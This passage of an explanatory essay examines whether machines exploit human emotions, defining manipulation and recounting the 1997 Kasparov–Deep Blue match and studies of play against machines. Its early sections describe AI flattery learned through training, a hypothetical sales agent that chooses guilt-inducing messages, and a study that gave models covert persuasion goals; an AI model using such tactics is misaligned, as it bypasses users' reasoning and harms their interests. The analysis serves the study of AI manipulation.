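# Whether machines can exploit human emotions, and the psychological disadvantage of facing an AI opponent

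## What it means for a machine to exploit emotion

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, resigned the second game of a match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. *Kasparov gets the blues in half-time draw* (Hartston, 1997) reported that grandmasters at the match soon found he could have drawn. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, Kasparov explained that he had trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not miss a line that let him draw. Deep Blue only calculated chess moves and had no information about his state of mind.

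The chess game is the best-known case in discussions of whether a machine can profit from the emotions of the people who face it, and whether those people start at a disadvantage because the machine does not share those emotions. These discussions now extend well beyond chess to other game-playing programs, automated bargaining, and chatbots that flatter their users or make them feel guilty about leaving. They tend to treat three questions as one, though each has its own answer.

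### Three questions

One question is whether a person plays or bargains worse against a machine than against a human of the same strength. The strength must be equal because a program that beats a grandmaster by calculating better has not put anybody at a psychological disadvantage. To find such a disadvantage, a researcher has to keep the quality of the opposition fixed and change only whether the player believes the opponent is a human or a machine. Kasparov's resignation suggests one possible cause, over-attribution, which means crediting a machine with more foresight or understanding than it has.

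Another question is whether a machine can choose an action because it exploits a weakness in the person facing it. A chess program might have data showing that club players handle knight endings badly when short of time, and so trade pieces to reach one when its opponent has four minutes left. The program needs an estimate of where people make mistakes, but this may not involve emotion, since the opponent could be calm throughout.

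A machine might also influence a person's decision by making them feel afraid, guilty, flattered or attached. For this to work, the message must produce the feeling, and the feeling must change the decision. A user may resent a chatbot's reproach and log off anyway. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, counted a model's manipulative messages separately from changes in what people believed and did. The frequency of the messages did not consistently predict their success. A transcript full of guilt-tripping and flattery is therefore not enough to show whether anyone acted differently because of it.

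Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other two. The resigned game is weak evidence about performance, since it is a single decision by a single player. Explaining the resignation does not require assuming that Deep Blue picked its moves to frighten the player.

### Pressure, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Pressure means the stakes, time limits, fear of error or loss of confidence that change how well a person makes decisions. A learner driver who parks neatly every Sunday but hits the kerb during a driving test is under pressure, even if the examiner only sits in the passenger seat. Nobody has to create pressure deliberately, so a person can feel it when facing a machine that has no intentions toward them.

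Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. They distinguish rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person free to think them over. From here on, "persuasion" on its own means rational persuasion. For example, a dentist persuades a patient by showing him the X-ray and explaining what an untreated cavity will do, while leaving him free to refuse treatment.

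A working definition of manipulation is steering someone's beliefs, feelings or choices by means that bypass or weaken their reasoning, often covertly. For example, a father sighs that he will be spending Christmas alone again, and his daughter cancels her trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips like this among the everyday tactics people call manipulative, along with nagging, peer pressure and playing up something the other person fears. Manipulation can also be open, since the target of nagging usually knows what is going on. Philosophers dispute most of the definition's terms. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, counts as a special case of manipulation.

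Influence is not manipulative merely because it appeals to emotion. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works through fear and may tell the smoker nothing new, but the fear fits the danger. The father's sigh is manipulative if he has three other invitations, because the feeling it evokes does not fit his situation.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of coercion in which the coercer reduces a person's acceptable choices to one. For example, a restaurant manager tells a waiter to work on Sunday or not come back. The waiter correctly reasons that he has only one tolerable choice, and takes it. Manipulation differs from coercion in that it interferes with the person's reasoning instead of relying on it.

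### Two kinds of machine

A chess engine chooses moves by searching ahead and evaluating positions. It generates its available moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth, then gives each resulting position a score, adding points for an extra pawn, for example, and subtracting some for an exposed king. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Suppose a risky move leads to a score of +3 if the opponent slips but −1 against the best reply, while a safe move leads to +0.5 whatever the opponent does. The engine plays the safe move, because 0.5 is better than −1. History of Information's *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue* puts that computer's speed at 200 million positions per second, but speed does not change the principle. The procedure takes no account of the opponent's nerves, or even of whether the opponent is human. To target a weakness,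 the engine also needs an estimate of how likely this particular opponent is to slip, which may make the risky move the better choice.

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a large network of adjustable numerical connections that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Developers build one in stages, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. In pre-training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. The resulting base model can imitate a textbook or a con man in a novel. Post-training refines it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, developers use those judgements to build a scoring rule that predicts what people will prefer, and further training shifts the model towards high-scoring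 answers. This training rewards approval, which usually but not always reflects quality. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an authoritative tone may win approval for wrong answers. They also argue that, unless developers add constraints, this training probably gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation.

Much of a language model's training score comes from people's judgments, unlike an engine's score, which comes from the board. Anything that influences those judgments, including the people's feelings, can affect what the model learns.

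### Four ways an emotional effect can arise

A frightened or flattered user looks much the same whatever the cause. Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation that designers intend from manipulation that a system learns without their intent, and accidental behaviour from behaviour that reliably serves some objective. Together, these distinctions give four cases.

A draughts program on an old laptop stalls for a minute before every move because a virus scanner is taking up the processor. Its opponent mistakes the stalls for deep thought, grows nervous and gives up a position she could have held. This emotional harm is an incidental effect, because neither the designers nor the system aimed at it. The remedy is to fix the fault and inform players better. An on-screen message explaining the delay would have spared her the worry.

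A designed effect is an emotional effect that people deliberately build into a system. For example, a gym's marketing department might script its chatbot to answer every cancellation request with a photograph of the member's trainer looking disappointed. Because someone at the gym chose this response, the gym can remove it, and a regulator or an angry customer knows who is responsible.

Learned effects are harder to trace. Suppose a company trains a homework tutor on pupils' ratings, and pupils give higher ratings when the tutor tells them they are gifted. After a few rounds of training, it tells every pupil this, including those who answer incorrectly. Training rewarded an emotional effect that no engineer specified, so the remedy has to change the training. If the company only blocks the word "gifted", the next round may well produce "brilliant". Carroll and colleagues describe two broader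 approaches. Designers can remove the incentive to influence users, by restricting what the system can do to people or by penalising influence heavily. Or they can hide the incentive, by having the system optimise as though its outputs had no effect on the parts of a user's mind that the designers want to protect. Both approaches involve a trade-off, since a tutor that is not allowed to influence pupils at all cannot teach them.

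Emotional pressure is a chosen tactic when a system selects it in the situation as a means to a goal it was given or has formed. Suppose an automated sales agent has instructions to sell a used car by Friday. A buyer mentions that her daughter starts a job on Monday and that no bus runs there. The agent lists the daughter in its planning notes, along with the price and the mileage, and writes the buyer two paragraphs about a young woman stranded at the roadside. It would have written to a different buyer about fuel consumption. Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" for behaviour that can be understood as planning how an action will affect an objective, and they add that they are not making a claim about the system's mind or moral status. Correcting the reward for flattery would not obviously help here, because the goal itself makes the tactic useful. The developer has to limit the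 means the agent may use, monitor it after release, and test it on many kinds of buyer.

Telling a learned effect from a chosen tactic takes an experiment. Researchers can change the situation so that inducing guilt no longer helps the system, then see whether it stops. A system that chooses its tactics should switch to another, while a habit from training should persist, at least for a while. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar proposal and report that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. Akbulut and colleagues instead varied the model's instructions. In one condition they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, which makes the result a designed effect. In another they gave it a covert goal without directing it to use those techniques, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. Manipulation under those instructions could be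 a learned effect or a chosen tactic, and comparing the conditions is not enough to tell which.

The categories can also blur over time. If the tutoring company sees that flattered pupils stay subscribed and keeps the flattery for that reason, a learned effect has become partly a designed one. This can happen without anyone explicitly considering the choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeated retraining and tuning may push a system towards whatever manipulative strategy earns the company most, even when each round of training uses only short-term measures.

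### Two opposed intuitions

Many people start by assuming that a player without nerves must have a lasting advantage over a player with them. Kasparov called his opponent "psychologically stable, undisturbed". The Canadian Encyclopedia's *chess master beats computer*, an article on his first match with Deep Blue, in 1996, described the computer as "glacially indifferent" to the intimidation that he often used on human rivals. The reasoning is that two equally skilled players can both miscalculate, but only the human can also blunder out of fatigue, dread or regret over yesterday's game, and those extra errors add up over a long match. The champion also gains nothing by trying to intimidate a computer. Practice may narrow the gap, though experienced people still get tired.

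The argument does not show how large the psychological disadvantage is. Kasparov, though exhausted, won the 1996 match against a machine just as indifferent as the one that beat him a year later. IBM had improved the machine between the two matches.

The contrary view is that a machine without understanding cannot exploit anyone, and that only the people using it can, because exploiting a fear requires recognising it as fear and seeing how it can be used. On this view, the casino's owners exploit the gambler and the slot machine is only their instrument, as the chatbot is the gym's. This view has considerable merit because it keeps the blame on somebody who can answer for it. Even Carroll and colleagues, who are willing to write of a system's intent, insist that designers remain responsible for what they build.

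The view is harder to defend when no person picked the tactic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations in a platform's content and notifications and keeps those that raise some target, such as purchases or time on the site. Although the algorithm understands nothing, it could settle on a design that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. A user who bought something out of misplaced guilt would lose the same money whether or not the design counts as manipulation. A defender of the view can reply that the people who set the algorithm running were careless about its methods, but philosophers disagree about whether carelessness is enough for manipulation.

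The two intuitions are compatible, because the one about nerves concerns how well the human performs, while the one about understanding concerns what the machine does and who is responsible for it. For example, Kasparov may well have been at a real disadvantage in 1997 against a machine that did not exploit his emotions.

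## The 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue

In the first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, Kasparov lost the opening game but won the match by 4 points to 2. (A win counts one point and a draw half a point.) According to heise's *Checkmate in 37 moves*, Deep Blue's 23rd move in that opening game unsettled him, and he suspected that a human had intervened. He reacted similarly in 1997 but did not recover, so alarm and suspicion alone cannot explain the second result.

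Kasparov and Deep Blue played their six-game rematch in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997, for a prize fund of $1.1 million. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points. IBM had doubled Deep Blue's speed and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who spent months playing against it to find the kinds of position it misjudged.

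Chess players write a move as the move number, a letter for the piece and the square where it lands. For example, 37.Be4 means that White's 37th move was bishop to e4. Three dots mark a move by Black, so 45...Qe3 means that Black's 45th move was queen to e3.

### Game 1: a win and an odd rook move

Kasparov had the white pieces and won in 45 moves. Deep Blue was already losing when, on its 44th move, it made a rook move that gave up any further resistance. IBM's team resigned after Kasparov's reply. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, later explained the move in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). He said Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but a software fault made it switch at the last second to a move he called random.

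According to a popular story, Kasparov lost the match because of this fault. Andy Boyd recounts in a University of Houston broadcast that the statistician Nate Silver argued in his book *The Signal and the Noise* that Kasparov took the strange move for a sign of superior intelligence. On this account, Kasparov was already afraid of the machine's foresight when he began Game 2. IBM had fixed the fault by then, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

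The evidence for the story is thin. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of the move, and he told Foo that he did not know whether his theory was true. Kasparov authorised his aide Mig Greengard to reply that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him. Kasparov has an obvious motive to deny it, but Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant in front of the audience after the game, and they thought that Deep Blue's play had matched his expectations. They do not mention the rook move in their account of the game.

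In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, chess programmer Bob Hyatt objected to a different part of the story, arguing that nobody would write an engine that picks a random move. Campbell's version does not require anyone to have written one, because a fault can produce an arbitrary move unintentionally.

Kasparov led 1–0.

### Game 2: the bishop move

Kasparov had Black the next day and chose a slow, closed opening, because programs of the time handled such positions badly. He made no obvious mistake but played passively, and after 35 moves his pieces had little room. His main hope was to push a pawn from e5 to e4, which would open lines for his queen and bishop.

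Deep Blue could have won two pawns by moving its queen to b6. Most programs would have taken them, giving Kasparov, who was playing Black, time to advance a pawn of his own. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and put its bishop on e4, directly in front of that pawn. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had a stock of lures that computers always took. When this one failed, he no longer knew what he was facing. Writing in *Time* after the match, Kasparov credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger".

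Schaeffer and Plaat explain the seemingly cautious bishop move as an ordinary result of comparing scores. Deep Blue first chose the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper and included Black's counterplay. The machine spent about 15 minutes on the decision, instead of its usual three, and its preferred line changed several times before it settled on the bishop move. This kept the material gains without freeing Black's pieces, and all of it lay within the depth that Deep Blue could search.

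Kasparov has never found this sufficient. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, a 2024 interview with Peter Doggers, he recalled asking why a machine would decline two or three pawns. IBM answered that taking them was too dangerous, which he called "a human evaluation". If three pawns were worth 300 points to the program and the bishop move scored 51, he wanted to see the 250 points of danger that made up the difference. The request was fair, though in principle the answer is simple, since the score covers the whole position and not just the pawns. He says IBM never showed him the figures.

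Benjamin deserves some of the credit. In *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a *New York Times* article, he said that Deep Blue had exchanged pawns too soon whenever doing so could open a file for a rook. The team therefore had to award points for a rook that stood on the right file before it opened. Game 2 fits this change closely. Deep Blue offered the exchange on move 19, stacked its heavy pieces behind the pawn and did not exchange until move 36.

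Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, checked the position with three later engines, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, and all of them chose 36.axb5, as Deep Blue had. Komodo also found that the queen move would have kept a strong advantage if White had followed it with the bishop move instead of taking pawns. The test shows that finding 36.axb5 takes no human judgement, but it cannot prove that Deep Blue found the move unaided in 1997.

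### Game 2: the resignation

After Deep Blue's 45th move, a rook to a6, Kasparov resigned. The score was 1–1.

Kasparov could have tried 45...Qe3, which brings the queen close to the white king. White can capture a bishop, but Black then aims for perpetual check, a series of checks that the king cannot escape, which draws the game. Deep Blue could have avoided this by exchanging queens and winning the endgame. Schaeffer and Plaat say that the perpetual check lay slightly beyond the depth of its search. Doggers reports that Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, instead blamed the oversight on a bug.

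Kasparov told Doggers that against a human he would have played 45...Qe3. Against the machine, he thought, "of course it can't miss it", and he resigned at once. He was over-attributing ability to the machine, taking the fact that it had entered the position as proof that the position contained no escape. That assumption was sensible for short tactical lines, which computers rarely got wrong even then, but this line was too long for it to hold. He had given much the same explanation in 1997, so he did not invent it later. Greengard repeated it to Foo in 2014, and IBM's Campbell also suggested that Kasparov missed the draw because he assumed Deep Blue could not make a mistake that would allow one.

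In points, Kasparov could only have gained by playing on. Resigning scores zero, while the queen move scores half a point if the draw holds and zero if it does not, so even a 10 per cent chance of holding is worth a twentieth of a point. A player gives that up only if he thinks the chance is close to nil, or if he puts a high value on resting and ending a humiliation. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that the humiliation mattered, a view that is compatible with Kasparov's.

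The draw Kasparov missed was hard to see. Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World* that it depends on quiet moves as well as checks, and that a fan following on the Internet was the first to point it out. A contributor to the forum thread *Deep Blue* recalls several people working all night with every computer they had to convince others of the draw. Kasparov heard about it the next day on Fifth Avenue, on the way to lunch. According to a passage from his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, reproduced in the thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, he stopped dead on the pavement with his hands on his head.

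During Game 3, IBM's project manager, C. J. Tan, announced that his team had given the queen move to Deep Blue to analyse and that, after several minutes, the machine had evaluated it as a draw, according to The Independent.

Later analysts disagree about whether 45...Qe3 would have drawn. After 46.Qxd6 Re8, White's best try is 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6, which keeps the white queen close enough to help block the checks. A contributor to the thread *Deep Blue Game 2* relays a claim that White stays ahead in every variation, but finds it odd because the consensus had long been a draw. Kasparov's 2017 book reportedly calls the final position lost. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, one user answers that 45...Qe3 does draw, even though engines at first give White a large advantage. For an endgame later in one line, another user's copy of Stockfish showed White ahead by the equivalent of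 seven pawns, while a third user there got 0.00, an equal position, from Komodo, Houdini and Stockfish.

Most opinion favours a draw, but these exchanges do not prove it. If the position was lost, Kasparov gave up some practical chances of a draw by resigning, rather than a certain half-point. His confidence would have suffered just as much, because in May 1997 nearly everyone around him believed he had thrown away a draw.

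### Games 3 to 5: three draws

Kasparov opened Game 3 with a modest pawn move meant to take Deep Blue out of its opening book, the moves its team had prepared in advance. He built a dominating position and gave up a pawn but could not win, which left the match tied at 1½–1½. Asked afterwards whether humans had helped Deep Blue in Game 2, he brought up Diego Maradona's illegal goal against England in 1986, which Maradona attributed to the hand of God. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Campbell was livid.

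In Game 4 Deep Blue played aimlessly, and Kasparov, with Black, gained a large advantage. Short of time, he simplified into an endgame that looked winning, but Deep Blue held the draw. Analysts soon found at least one win he had missed. When the audience asked about this, he shrugged and admitted he might have missed some wins. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he looked beaten, although the match was tied 2–2.

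After two rest days, Game 5 went much the same way. Kasparov had an advantage, but Deep Blue defended resourcefully and the game ended in a draw by repetition, leaving the score at 2½–2½. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2015) checked the game with a modern engine and found another missed win. According to The Independent, this game broke Kasparov's spirit. Afterwards he stayed in the playing room to demand that the arbiter seal the logs of Deep Blue's calculations. Chabris reports that he also told the audience he was afraid, because Deep Blue made decisions that no computer could yet make.

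### Game 6: nineteen moves

The last game took place the next day, 11 May. On his seventh move Kasparov, playing Black, pushed a pawn to h6 to chase away a knight. Players usually develop a bishop first, because the early pawn move allows White to give up the knight for a pawn on e6 and trap the black king in the centre. Deep Blue did this at once. Kasparov resigned after its 19th move, about an hour into the game, and lost the match by 3½ to 2½.

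Most observers took the pawn move for a slip. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had reversed two moves, and Chabris writes that Kasparov's spokesman confirmed this. But in 2024 Kasparov told Doggers, "I just believed it would never take on e6." Programs of the period generally would not give up a piece without a concrete return, and his team had seen a commercial program retreat the knight in this position. According to Malcolm Pein, a chess master whom Doggers quotes, the team had convinced themselves that Deep Blue took its openings from that program, although Pein told them that it did not.

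If the later account is right, Kasparov lost Game 6 because he underestimated the machine, the opposite of the error that led him to resign Game 2. He was right about how engines chose moves but overlooked the people who had filled the opening book. Even so, he says he still does not understand why he played the move.

Kasparov partly blames the schedule. The players had a rest day after Game 2 and two after Game 4, but none between the last two games. He told Doggers that he had needed an extra day to sleep and clear his head, and that agreeing to the schedule was his own mistake. Publicity was also a factor, as *Newsweek* had called the match "The Brain's Last Stand" and he felt that he was defending humanity.

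### The cheating dispute

Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster had steered Deep Blue at critical moments, above all at 37.Be4. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* (2010) summarises a talk at Google in which he answered the objection that no available grandmaster was stronger than he was. He argued that the helper would not have to dictate the moves, and that even a weaker player could decide a game by guiding the computer at a few strategic moments.

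The alleged method is plausible, but nobody has produced evidence that it was used. According to Chabris, the official appeals committee and almost all independent observers rejected the accusation. Kasparov's own computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, told the *New York Times* that Fritz, a commercial program with about a thousandth of Deep Blue's power, reproduced 80 per cent of its moves within a minute or so. Fritz took six to eight hours to find most of the rest, and never found a handful of them, perhaps 1 per cent. Friedel concluded that the difference lay in the programming.

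IBM did little to help outsiders check. Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he had still not received the complete printouts he had requested. Chabris reports that Kasparov did get the log for the disputed part of Game 2 after the match, but his spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. According to The Conversation, IBM released the detailed logs after it had decommissioned the machine. However, comments posted under Benjamin's name below Albert Silver's article say that Kasparov saw the logs straight after the match, and that they list every move played as the machine's preferred choice just beforehand.

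Kasparov told Doggers that Deep Blue crashed and restarted more than once. The computer scientist Ken Thompson was there to monitor fair play, but Kasparov believed that even an expert like him could not verify what was running after a restart. He called the experience "psychologically very unpleasant". Whether or not anyone tampered with the machine, the question distracted him from the games.

### What IBM's team did

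In 2009 Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who had helped train Deep Blue, discussed the match in an interview with Dirk Jan ten Geuzendam, the editor of *New in Chess*. He talked about programmed delays, a Russian-speaking guard and the preparation for Game 6. The magazine published the interview in issue 5 and a letter of reply from Kasparov in issue 7 (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009, *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'*).

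The delays affected what Kasparov could infer from the clock. According to Fry's second-hand account in *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?*, Deep Blue would finish calculating and then delay its move, sometimes for several minutes, so that it seemed to be struggling. That would have encouraged Kasparov to underestimate the machine, whereas he resigned Game 2 because he overestimated it. The delays may have made Deep Blue harder to read in general, but they do not explain that resignation, which was the decision that mattered most. They also do not explain the long think before the bishop move, which Schaeffer and Plaat attribute to the search itself.

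A list of possible improvements that Tan drew up in March 1996 makes the story more credible. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*, it included ways to exploit an opponent's shortage of time and to disguise the computer's strategy, so the team had thought about the human opponent from the start. But the team also tried and discarded some of its ideas, so the list is not proof that Deep Blue used the delays in any particular game.

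Citing Illescas, Kasparov says that IBM replaced the guard near his rest room with someone who spoke Russian and could follow Kasparov's remarks to his assistant, Yury Dokhoian. Deep Blue had no part in the eavesdropping he describes, and if Kasparov learned of it only from Illescas, it cannot have upset him during the match.

Illescas also said that the team had worked on the Game 6 opening on the morning of the game. Kasparov found this deeply suspicious because he had never played the variation before. However, he had begun Game 4 with the same first move, so the team had good reason to look at the opening when preparing for another game with the same colours. Doggers later pointed out to Illescas by email that Hsu and Benjamin both said the knight sacrifice had been added to the opening book weeks before the game. Illescas deferred to Benjamin, who knew that opening better. Kasparov did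 not change his mind when Doggers told him this.

IBM's conduct also made it hard for Kasparov to judge his opponent. He had insisted on access to Deep Blue's games, but the contract covered only games from official competitions, and the machine had played none. IBM's team could study his whole career, while he had almost no way to learn the rebuilt machine's limits and could easily overestimate or underestimate it.

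With the people's actions separated from the machine's, most of the effects on Kasparov turn out to be incidental.

| Episode | Cause | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Odd rook move, Game 1 | Software fault | Incidental, if it alarmed him at all |
| Bishop move, Game 2 | Deep Blue's search, with evaluation tuned by the team | Incidental: the team wanted strong moves |
| Overlooked draw, Game 2 | Limited search depth or a bug | Incidental |
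| Delayed moves | IBM's team, on Illescas's account | Designed |
| Russian-speaking guard | IBM's staff | Neither: the aim was information |
| Crashes and restarts | Technical failure | Incidental |
| Withheld logs | IBM's decision | Incidental, unless IBM meant to unsettle him |
| Knight sacrifice, Game 6 | Opening book prepared by people | Incidental: the aim was to win the game |
| No rest day before Game 6 | Schedule that both sides accepted | Incidental |

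IBM's handling of the logs is the hardest case to classify. One reader of Albert Silver's article reports that some people call it "psychological warfare". Comments posted under Benjamin's name attribute it to indifference, saying that IBM saw no reason to satisfy people it regarded as conspiracy theorists. Either motive would have left Kasparov equally frustrated, and nobody has documented a hostile motive.

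### Did psychology decide the match?

When Doggers suggested that Kasparov had lost the match psychologically, Kasparov replied that there was no doubt about it. He wrote in *Deep Thinking*, in a passage that Fry quotes, that he had worried so much about what Deep Blue might be able to do that he failed to notice how badly he was playing.

The programmers Schaeffer and Plaat put more weight on the chess. They called Game 2 magnificent and thought that the fuss about the missed draw distracted from it. They attributed the result to a much improved machine, Kasparov's poor preparation and openings that did not suit him. This is persuasive for the first 44 moves of Game 2, in which he was outplayed before he had any draw to miss. But they also believed that he had played the better chess over the whole match and failed to convert his chances, so nerves could still have played a large part. Psychology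 also affected his preparation, which went wrong partly because he refused to believe that the machine could be so much better than commercial programs.

They were also sceptical of his complaints about IBM being both opponent and sponsor, noting that this had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. However, as Kasparov points out, the Association for Computing Machinery organised the 1996 match and IBM took over only in 1997, which weakens the comparison.

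Deep Blue won the match by one point. If Kasparov had drawn Game 2 and nothing else had changed, the match would have ended 3–3. But according to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue missed a draw in Game 1, and correcting both oversights returns the score to 3½–2½ in the machine's favour. If Kasparov had also converted the wins he missed in Games 4 and 5, he would have won the match by the same score. These recalculations show how close the match was, but do not show which mistakes came from fear.

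Missed wins are poor evidence of fear, because Kasparov missed them against people too. In December 1996, five months before the rematch, he spent six hours trying to beat Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, but the game was drawn. Friedel recalls in an article reprinted by ChessBase that Kasparov had considered a winning pawn move and rejected it because he thought it did not work. The resignation in Game 2 is different because Kasparov himself says he would have chosen differently against a human, and he gives the reason.

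## How people play when the opponent is a machine

Kasparov said he resigned Game 2 in 1997 because he trusted the machine not to miss a draw. Such trust is one of several reasons a person might do worse against a machine than against an equally strong human. A machine also has no face to read and cannot be intimidated. It rarely makes gross mistakes and never tires, and it may be so good that the person stops trying. Each of these would leave different evidence, and researchers have looked for only some of it.

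Much of the discussion relies on famous matches. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the German chess program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a later version in Bonn in 2006. Kasparov drew 3–3 with the program Deep Junior in 2003. In the board game Go, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. These matches had no control group. Kramnik blundered against Deep Fritz, but nobody can replay those games against a human who makes the same moves, so the blunders do not show that he would have played better against a person.

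### Over-attribution

A researcher could test for over-attribution by giving strong players the same positions and telling half that they face an engine and half that they face a grandmaster. If the first group resigned more often, or avoided promising lines more often, the label alone would have changed their decisions. The matches offer only the players' own explanations, and Kasparov's is the clearest.

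Kramnik's resignation in Game 6 of the 2002 match looks like a repeat of Kasparov's. He gave up a knight on move 19 for an attack on the black king, Fritz defended, and he resigned on move 34. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard tried to work out how Fritz would have won, and could not. ChessBase's *Did Mig find a draw for Kramnik in game six?* (2002) reports his conclusion that Kramnik could very probably have drawn, because his two rooks would have had an exposed king to attack. ChessBase makes Fritz, but it had no obvious reason to play down its own program's win.

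Kramnik's reasons for this resignation were more ordinary than Kasparov's and could also lead a player to resign against a human. He had seen that capturing a certain bishop would give Fritz a new queen, and he found no other way to continue. ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* reports that he also had only minutes left on his clock.

Game 5 of Kasparov's match with Deep Junior is also ambiguous. On its tenth move, the program unexpectedly gave up a bishop for a pawn beside Kasparov's king. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* reports that he did not want to risk analysing the attack at the board and quickly forced a draw. He overestimated the program only if the attack was weaker than he feared. Programs already calculated such attacks very well, so his caution may have been good judgement.

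### No face to read and nobody to intimidate

Veselin Topalov, who won the world chess federation's championship in 2005, told Reuters that he found it fun to play computers, but that "the psychological duel does not exist" and a player cannot bluff. A player who usually gains an occasional half point by unsettling people will score less against a machine, even if he plays just as well. Researchers could measure this loss by hiding human opponents behind a screen. If his results fell as much against a hidden human as against an equally strong machine, the lack of face-to-face contact would be enough to explain the drop.

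A machine might also be a less stressful opponent because it does not stare back. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people competing against human and computer opponents, and pooled the results of nine. The studies measured arousal through questionnaires, heart rate, sweating and facial muscles. Arousal was about 1.2 standard deviations higher against humans (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores usually spread). That is a very large difference, and the opposite of what one would expect if machines were especially nerve-racking.

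However, the estimate for arousal comes from only two studies, both of video games. In both, participants actually played a human in one condition and a computer in the other, so the opponents may have differed in how they played as well as in how they were labelled. Ito was also studying enjoyment, not quality of play, and lower arousal could mean either that players were calmer or that they were bored.

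### A robot that insults its opponent

Designers can give a machine a face and a voice, which lets it put pressure on an opponent who cannot pressure it back. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019), Roth, Reig and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 40 people play a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot. The robot encouraged half of them with comments such as telling them they were great players. It told the others that they were terrible players or that their play had become confused. The comments did not depend on how well anyone was playing, and the robot used the same optimal strategy throughout, so the emotional effect came from the researchers' design.

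In each of 35 rounds, the participant chose one of eight gates. The screen showed each gate's reward, its penalty and the probability that a guard stood behind it. A gate is worth, on average, its reward times the chance of no guard, minus its penalty times the chance of a guard. For example, a gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a 25 per cent chance of a guard is worth 8 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 5 points. Participants learned their results only at the end, so they could not check the robot's comments against their scores as they played.

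Roth and colleagues then estimated how consistently people chose the better gates. In their model, the probability of choosing a gate is proportional to e^(λU), where U is the gate's value. If λ is zero, the person chooses at random, and the higher λ is, the more reliably the person picks the best gate. The estimate was 0.51 for the insulted group and 0.58 for the encouraged group. If there were only two gates, one worth a point more than the other, the insulted group would choose the better gate about 62 per cent of the time and the encouraged group about 64 per cent.

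The researchers concluded that discouraging comments made people play less rationally, but the evidence is weak. They report no significance test for the difference in λ, and the insulted participants won slightly more often, in 16 cases out of 20, compared with 15 for the encouraged participants. The study had no group with a silent robot, so the encouragement may have helped rather than the insults doing harm. Talk of any kind may also have been distracting. Twelve participants, including four whom the robot had encouraged, thought one of its goals was to distract them.

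Results from a second session weaken the conclusion further. Some participants played again with the robot's tone reversed, and λ rose on average by 21 per cent for those who went from insults to encouragement and by 28 per cent for those who went from encouragement to insults. Roth and colleagues suggest that the early encouragement had a lasting benefit, but practice is a simpler explanation, since both groups improved. Among these returning players, those who were insulted in the first session had also played more rationally in that session, with a λ of 0.39 against 0.23 for those who were encouraged.

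The comments affected people's feelings. Participants who heard encouragement reported being happier after the game, and one who heard insults said the robot "kept making me doubt myself". The study provides stronger evidence that a robot can change an opponent's mood than that it can make the opponent play worse.

### No hope of an unforced error

A player in a bad position against a human can keep the game going and hope for a blunder, but Topalov said that one cannot count on this against a computer. The Washington Times (2006) described the same problem in Kramnik's second match with Deep Fritz, where near-perfect play got him only draws and the program quickly exploited any slip.

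An opponent that makes fewer mistakes is stronger. Facing it would be a psychological disadvantage only if the human also played worse because they expected no blunders, for example by resigning too early or taking reckless risks. To show this, a study would need two opponents of equal overall strength, one that constantly plays slightly inaccurate moves but never blunders, and one that plays almost perfectly but occasionally blunders. It would have to find that people make worse decisions against the first.

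The best large-scale data on chess errors show how differently humans and engines make mistakes, though they do not include this comparison. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) analysed 10,317 games that people played in 208 tournaments between 2010 and 2012, along with games between engines. They used strong engines to evaluate each position, then looked at how many points the players went on to score.

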